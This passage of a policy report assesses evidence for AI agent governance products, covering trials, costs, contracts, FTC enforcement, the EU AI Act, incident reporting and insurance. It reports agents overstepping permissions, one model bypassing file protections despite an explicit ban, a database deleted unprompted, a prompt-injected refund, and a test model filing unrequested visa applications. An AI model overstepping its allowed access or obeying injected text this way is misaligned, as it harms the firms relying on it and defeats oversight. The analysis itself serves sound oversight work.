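Lim and Neo observed the behaviour they were looking for in 1% to 94% of cases, depending mainly on the scenario. A vendor that chooses the scenarios can therefore make the problem look large or small. The buyer should choose the scenarios before seeing what the product catches, and include harmless tasks that look suspicious to test for false alarms.

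If people act on the product's verdicts, the firm can also plant wrong verdicts. In Microsoft's email trial, some malicious emails carried a false "safe" verdict from the agent. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Such tests deceive staff, so the firm needs to get ethical approval beforehand and explain the test to them afterwards.

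### Why fewer unauthorised actions may not mean fewer losses

Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 unauthorised actions a year. Of these, 990 cost $20 each to fix and ten cost $20,000 each. A product that prevents 700 of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones reduces unauthorised actions by 70% but losses by only 6%. The product might increase losses if managers trust it so much that they let agents make larger payments, because one additional $20,000 mistake would more than cancel the $14,000 the product saves.

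Medical researchers call a stand-in measure of this kind a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* gives the example of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected the drugs to reduce deaths, but they increased them. Other surrogates, such as blood pressure, are reliable. Trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new blood-pressure drug doesn't have to count them. Ellenberg (1993) explains the reasoning in *Surrogate endpoints*.

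Unauthorised actions by agents don't yet have that kind of support, so the firm should grade their severity before the trial and report the serious ones separately. It should also record actual losses, even if there are too few to analyse, so that other researchers can combine the losses from several trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) makes the same recommendation for medical trials.

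### Cheaper steps and hidden costs

A firm may be able to prevent many unauthorised actions without buying anything, by removing permissions that agents don't need or choosing agent software that asks before it continues. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several coding agents. The model overstepped in up to 27.7% of runs in software that let it proceed, compared with 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks first. The programs also differ in other ways. Answering requests for approval takes staff time, and the requests help only if people read them, which Claude Code's users often seem not to do.

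Written instructions take even less effort, but how well they work depends on the model. An explicit ban on bypassing file protections stopped two of the three models that Lim and Neo tested, but the third, Kimi K3, continued to bypass them.

The firm should take inexpensive steps, such as tightening permissions, before the trial so that it can measure what the product adds. Suppose agents perform 250,000 tasks a year and tighter permissions lower the rate of unauthorised actions from 20 to 8 per 1,000 tasks. If the product then halves that rate, it prevents 1,000 unauthorised actions a year.

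| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | – | $36,000 |
| Setup and upkeep | 150 hours at $80 | $12,000 |
| Legitimate tasks blocked by mistake | 0.5% of tasks, 10 minutes each, at $80 an hour | $16,700 |
| Total | | $64,700 |

The product costs about $65 for each unauthorised action it prevents. In a trial before the firm tightened permissions, the figure would have been $26. If each action costs $20 to fix, preventing them saves only $20,000 a year. To cover the remaining $44,700 of its annual cost, the product would also have to prevent one loss of $116,000, Coalition's average, about every 31 months.

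The table leaves out the risk created by the product's own access. A gateway that holds the keys to a firm's systems gives attackers another target, as the LiteLLM attack showed. Read-only access to logs may be enough during the month of recording. Before the firm switches blocking on, the vendor should explain why the product needs each further permission.

### Contract terms worth asking for

A buyer has the most influence before it signs. These terms would make the vendor's assertions easier to check:

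- The buyer may test the product and publish the results without the vendor's consent.
- The buyer can leave without a fee if the trial misses a target that both sides set in advance, such as 40% fewer unauthorised actions with no more than 0.5% of legitimate tasks blocked.
- The buyer owns the logs and can export them, including after the contract ends. Lowenstein's *Part A*, a law firm's guide to assessing these vendors, explains that regulators, plaintiffs and business customers want to see what a system did, who had authorised it, and what the organisation knew at the time.
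- The vendor discloses how many customers it has had, including former ones, how long each used the product, and how many had incidents.
- The vendor announces changes to models, thresholds and default settings early enough for the buyer to repeat its planted cases.
- The vendor reports any compromise of its own systems or software within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and accepts liability in proportion to the access it holds.
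- The contract limits price increases and lets the buyer leave if the vendor changes hands.

The last term matters because this market is changing quickly. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) lists 83 tools, of which 23 have a recorded acquisition. Of the 62 that aren't purely open source, 38 have no public price, so buyers should also compare quotes. A small firm probably can't get all these terms from a large vendor. A short contract and the right to export logs are the most useful, because they let the firm check the product and leave.

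### What small buyers can do

A firm with three teams and no statistician can't run a trial like this alone, but 70 such firms can provide as many teams as one very large firm. A trade association or university could recruit them, agree on common definitions and draw lots for which firms switch blocking on first. Medical researchers regularly organise studies of this size. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials*, a review of British trials, found that the trials randomised a median of 44 groups, such as households.

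A vendor could run such a trial even more easily. Many new customers start by recording without blocking anyway, so the vendor could ask for volunteers and randomly assign them to switch blocking on after one month or after three. Both groups would eventually get the full product, and the vendor would only need to analyse its logs to get randomised evidence.

A firm that can't join a shared trial can run a short version itself in about three weeks. It first removes access that its agents don't need, then has the product record actions for two weeks without blocking any. The firm checks 100 of the actions that the product would have blocked to see how many were harmful. Finally, it turns blocking on and runs 20 planted harmful cases and 20 harmless lookalikes. If the product stops all 20 harmful cases, the firm can be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 14% of similar ones.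 The firm will learn whether the product catches the actions it fears most and how much ordinary work the product interrupts, but it can't predict its losses from these results.

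## What regulators and insurers can require

A buyer can test a product on its own agents, but can't force a vendor to disclose evidence or find out what happened at other firms. Regulators and insurers can penalise unsupported advertising, require particular controls, collect data on incidents, and set conditions for insurance.

### Evidence before the advertisement

American law already requires advertisers to have evidence for any objective claim about a product before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls this evidence a "reasonable basis" in its policy statement (FTC, 1984). How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and the cost of the evidence. A vendor that advertises "tests prove" must have tests that prove its claim. A vendor that gathers the evidence only after making the claim has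 still broken the law, though the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about health benefits and safety features, a higher standard than it sets for other claims. A claim that a product treats a serious disease needs at least one randomised trial that measures the disease itself or a validated surrogate. One precedent the notice cites concerns POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice maker. The notice has no such rule for security products, so an advertiser needs better evidence to claim that juice treats heart disease than to claim that a guardrail protects against data theft.

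The FTC has enforced the rule against the makers of three AI products that, like guardrails, have to recognise something. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| Company and product | Assertion | What the FTC alleged | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapon scanners | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items, cuts labour costs by 70% | Missed weapons; up to 50% false alarms at higher sensitivity | No unsupported assertions; some schools may cancel their contracts |
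| IntelliVision, facial recognition | No gender or racial bias; trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence; trained on images of about 100,000 people | No assertions about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | About 53% accuracy on non-academic text | No assertions about accuracy without reliable evidence, which it must keep |

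The Evolv case is the closest parallel to agent guardrails. According to the FTC, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. A guardrail vendor could likewise advertise a high detection rate measured at one threshold and a low false-positive rate measured at another. Each figure would be accurate, but customers could not get both at the same time. A regulator could prevent this by requiring vendors to publish both rates at the same setting, preferably the default.

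Evolv had also advertised a report by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). A buyer who sees an "independent" test of a guardrail should therefore ask who chose the test cases and who edited the report.

Workado's detector failed because its model was trained on the wrong kind of text. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the model could classify academic writing, but customers submitted marketing copy. It did little better than a coin toss on non-academic text. A guardrail tested on chat messages could fail in the same way on tool calls. The proposed order required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. If every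 agent governance vendor had to do this, buyers could check the test cases and settings before speaking to a salesperson.

### What advertising law leaves out

Vendors can obey these rules without any evidence that their products reduce incidents. A vendor that advertises "blocks 95% of attacks in our tests" needs only the tests to support that claim. The FTC's rule also covers what an advertisement implies, so a vendor might need evidence of fewer incidents if reasonable buyers would infer that from the ad. Nobody knows yet how much evidence would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note on the Workado case, describes the standards for AI performance as still developing.

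The penalties are also weak. Ferguson says that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC can't recover money for past violations through the kind of lawsuit it brought against Evolv. It could only stop Evolv from enforcing some existing contracts, which Ferguson considered the very edge of its authority. The FTC says a company that breaks a final order of the kind IntelliVision accepted faces a penalty of up to $51,744 per violation. A vendor that has never been under an order may therefore decide that an exaggerated claim is worth the risk.

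The FTC is investigating AI developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC hasn't published any findings. Because it asked for both marketing material and incident records, it could compare what the companies advertised with what they knew, which buyers can't do.

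### Mandatory logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires controls on high-risk AI systems. These systems must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee them, override their output and stop them. A firm that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first date is 16 months later than originally planned, but the duties haven't changed (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026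 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

The listed uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that rejects job applicants would normally fall under the rules. An online shop's refund agent would not, even if it could pay out thousands of dollars a day.

There is a case for requiring logs even if they don't prevent incidents, because investigators need them to find out what an agent did and researchers need them to find out which controls worked. Human oversight is meant to prevent harm, but the evidence that it does is poor. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved an obviously dangerous command. A firm could satisfy an oversight rule by employing people who approve almost everything. A better rule would require the firm to mix some harmful test requests in with the real ones and report how many its staff refused.

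American guidance is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. It advises them to give agents only the access they need, restrict network connections to a list of permitted addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures would have addressed most of the 2026 test incidents, in which agents had open internet access. NIST is also working on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of its series on the subject.

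If a regulator used the agencies' definition of a "control incident" to count losses, it would miss those caused by prompt injection. The definition covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. It would include an agent deleting a database on its own initiative, but not one paying a $900 refund because of a hidden line in an email, since that line counts as an instruction. A product that stopped every prompt injection could therefore leave the official count unchanged. Regulators should count both kinds of event and record the cause separately.

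### 110 requirements that few contractors met

A mandate can also fail because firms don't comply. The United States required defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements by 1 January 2018. Barnir, Gandal and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cost-Benefit Approach to Optimizing Security Precaution Adoption* that adoption has been minimal, mostly because small and medium firms can't afford it. They propose a method for choosing precautions within a limited budget.

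A shorter list of requirements can prevent more incidents overall, even if it protects each firm less, because more firms may comply. Suppose a long list cuts a firm's incidents by 60% but only 10% of firms comply, while a short list cuts them by 30% and 70% comply. If all firms start with the same risk, the long list prevents 6% of all incidents and the short one 21%. The long list would prevent more only if over 35% of firms complied.

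For agents, regulators and insurers could require a short list of controls: removing unneeded access, restricting network connections, keeping logs and naming a person responsible for each agent. Most firms can do this with software they already have. Someone still has to check compliance. The Defense Department began adding assessment requirements to new contracts only in November 2025, almost eight years after the deadline for contractors to comply.

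### Incident reports and a compulsory survey

Two state laws require reports of serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours.

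Neither law requires reports from a firm that only deploys agents. California's definition of an incident also mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted company database would not normally count. The reports will help the states monitor the largest developers, but they won't show whether a gateway or guardrail protects an ordinary business.

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced a broader duty for all AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just reported that a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a government website. The task force didn't specify any penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Companies may also hesitate to report because the task force's co-chair, Ferguson, heads the FTC, which is investigating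 two of them. The task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent. That could increase reporting, but it would also weaken the threat of punishment.

To be useful for judging products, an incident report would have to record much more than the event.

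| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of agents and monthly tasks | Allows a rate instead of a count |
| Products in place, with installation dates | Shows which ones the firm had before the incident |
| Settings, such as log-only mode and thresholds | A product that only records can't block anything |
| The agent's permissions | Shows whether removing access would have been enough |
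| Which controls blocked, noticed or missed the action | Records partial successes as well as failures |
| Money lost and time to recover | Separates serious incidents from trivial ones |

The reports should also include near-misses, because they are often the only visible sign that a control worked. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

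Even perfect incident reports would come only from firms that had incidents. Israel's compulsory survey avoids this problem because a broad sample of businesses must answer questions about their controls, whether or not they had an incident. A voluntary survey would probably get fewer answers, and firms with an embarrassing incident might be the least willing to take part.

A statistics office could add questions about agents to such a survey. Suppose 5% of firms that use agents but have no governance product have a harmful agent incident each year, and the product halves that rate. The formula in the first section gives about 900 firms per group, so 1,800 replies would be enough if half the firms had the product. If only a tenth had it, the survey would need about 3,700 replies. The office should question the same firms every year to reduce bias from reverse causation, though confounding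 would remain.

### Will insurers cover agents?

Insurers can require controls without a new law, because a firm that wants cover has to accept their conditions. Mauro and Grossman (2025) point out in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* that insurers can also see claims from firms with and without a control. The report, which the insurer Coalition funded, argues that insurers should do more to prevent incidents instead of mainly paying for the damage.

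Some insurers are instead trying to avoid covering AI losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management liability policies. It applies to almost any use of AI.

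Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent either. Such policies typically pay when someone breaks into a system or a security measure fails. If an agent with valid access deletes a database without any attacker, the insurer may argue that neither has happened. Buyers should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the policy covers this case and prompt injection. Exclusions also limit what anyone can learn about agent governance products, because uncovered losses don't appear in insurance claims data.

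Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for agents with certification against a standard called AIUC-1, which covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. To certify a firm, auditors check its controls and testers try to make its agent misbehave.

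A test of the agent is more informative than a questionnaire, but AIUC-1 doesn't yet have public outcome evidence. Insurers have offered discounts for certification before. In 1997 AIG sold one of the first cyber insurance policies and cut the yearly premium from $2,500 to $1,875 for websites with a certified security audit. Steven Haase, the broker who helped create the policy, said at the time that there were no real actuarial studies of internet commerce. The 25% discount must therefore have been largely a guess, and it isn't evidence that certified sites had a quarter fewer losses. A discount for AIUC-1 will be better evidence once insurers have several years of losses to base it on.

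AIUC has an incentive to set a demanding standard if it loses money when certified agents fail. That incentive is weaker if another insurer carries the risk and AIUC earns a commission on each policy. A buyer can ask who pays for the losses and how many certified agents have led to an insurance claim.

### Getting insurers to publish their losses

Insurers have reasons both to publish data on agents and to withhold it. Loss records help them set better prices than their competitors, so a full release would give away that advantage. But reports attract customers, which is partly why Coalition and At-Bay publish theirs. Those reports usually leave out the number of customers with each product.

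Regulators could fill this gap at little cost. American state regulators already collect the number of cyber policies and claims from insurers. They could also ask how many policyholders use agents, how many of those have each type of control, and how many claims came from each group. Combining insurers' figures would hide each company's prices. It would also provide the thousands of policies a comparison needs, which a new insurer of agents is unlikely to have by itself.

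Small firms would still be underrepresented. Mauro and Grossman cite an estimate that 80% of large corporations have cyber insurance but only 10% of small and medium-sized firms do. They suggest bundling, in which an insurer sells a security service with the policy and rewards customers for using it. Bundling could reach firms that can't judge products themselves, although the insurer would profit from the service it recommends.

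Some American states let insurers offer such bundles and others don't, and Mauro and Grossman propose comparing results between the two groups. This would be fairer than comparing buyers with non-buyers, because a firm doesn't choose its state's law. Researchers would also need data from before the rules diverged, in case the states already had different loss rates.

### Mandates and insurance in a simulation

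Only one study here directly compares mandates with insurance, and it uses a simulation. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) modelled defenders who decide how much to spend on security. Requiring each defender to invest at least 2% of its resources per round produced better overall results than free choice, even when defenders made perfect decisions for themselves. Cyber insurance did little to improve the results.

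Even a firm that judges its own costs and benefits perfectly can buy too little security, because a break-in at one firm also harms others. Suppose a control costs a firm $10,000 and saves it $8,000, but also saves its customers and suppliers $6,000. The firm won't buy it, although the total saving of $14,000 exceeds the cost. An AI agent can create the same problem when it has access to another firm's systems.

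The simulation is a good argument for some kind of minimum, but it can't show which controls to require. Its finding that a spending minimum reduces losses depends on the assumption that security spending works, and the American hospitals that bought more security products did not report fewer breaches. The 2% minimum also helps only if firms obey it, and most defence contractors did not obey the security requirements set for them. The insurance result isn't final either, because an insurer that only pays for losses may prevent few of them, while one that refuses to cover agents with unnecessary access might prevent more.

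### Require controls now, or wait for evidence?

Supporters of immediate mandates can point out that agents are already causing harm and that good outcome evidence will take years. By then, agents and products may have changed so much that the evidence no longer applies. Some controls also have an obvious mechanism. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it through that account, regardless of trial results. And firms that harm others through careless use of agents have too little reason to act voluntarily.

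Opponents can reply that plausible controls often disappoint. Phishing training seemed sensible too, but it barely changed what staff did in randomised trials. Mandating a particular product also guarantees its vendors' sales whether or not the product works, and a gateway that holds many access keys can give attackers a new way in. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and argues that the EU's postponement only gained time. Perhaps the best argument for waiting is that once every firm has to use a control, researchers can't compare firms with and without it, so a useless requirement could survive for decades.

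A temporary rule can meet both concerns if the regulator builds an evaluation into it. Suppose agent incidents cost the average firm $20,000 a year, and a control costs $3,000 a year. The regulator thinks the control is equally likely to cut those losses by 40% or to do nothing. The table shows the average gain or loss per firm over ten years.

| Policy | If the control works | If it does nothing | Average |
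|---|---|---|---|
| Require it at every firm for ten years | +$50,000 | −$30,000 | +$10,000 |
| Wait, with no trial | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Require it at half the firms for two years, then decide | +$45,000 | −$3,000 | +$21,000 |

The temporary rule does best because it gives up little if the control works and avoids eight years of wasted spending if it doesn't. This assumes that the trial costs nothing extra and correctly shows whether the control works. An immediate mandate for everyone would be better if the regulator were more than about 84% sure that the control works.

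Removing unnecessary access and blocking unneeded network connections cost little, and it is clear how they work, so regulators can require them now. Logs are worth requiring for the data alone. The benefits of guardrails, monitoring products and routine human approval are less certain, so a regulator should require them only under a temporary rule.

Such a rule could give firms different starting dates by lottery, which is easier to defend than exempting some of them permanently. The regulator would decide beforehand which outcomes to count and how large a reduction would justify the cost. It would collect the same data from all firms, and the rule would expire unless the results showed that reduction. The EU's new timetable gives every firm with a listed high-risk use the same deadline of December 2027. With a year left, European regulators could still recruit volunteers to adopt the oversight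 rules early and choose by lottery who goes first.
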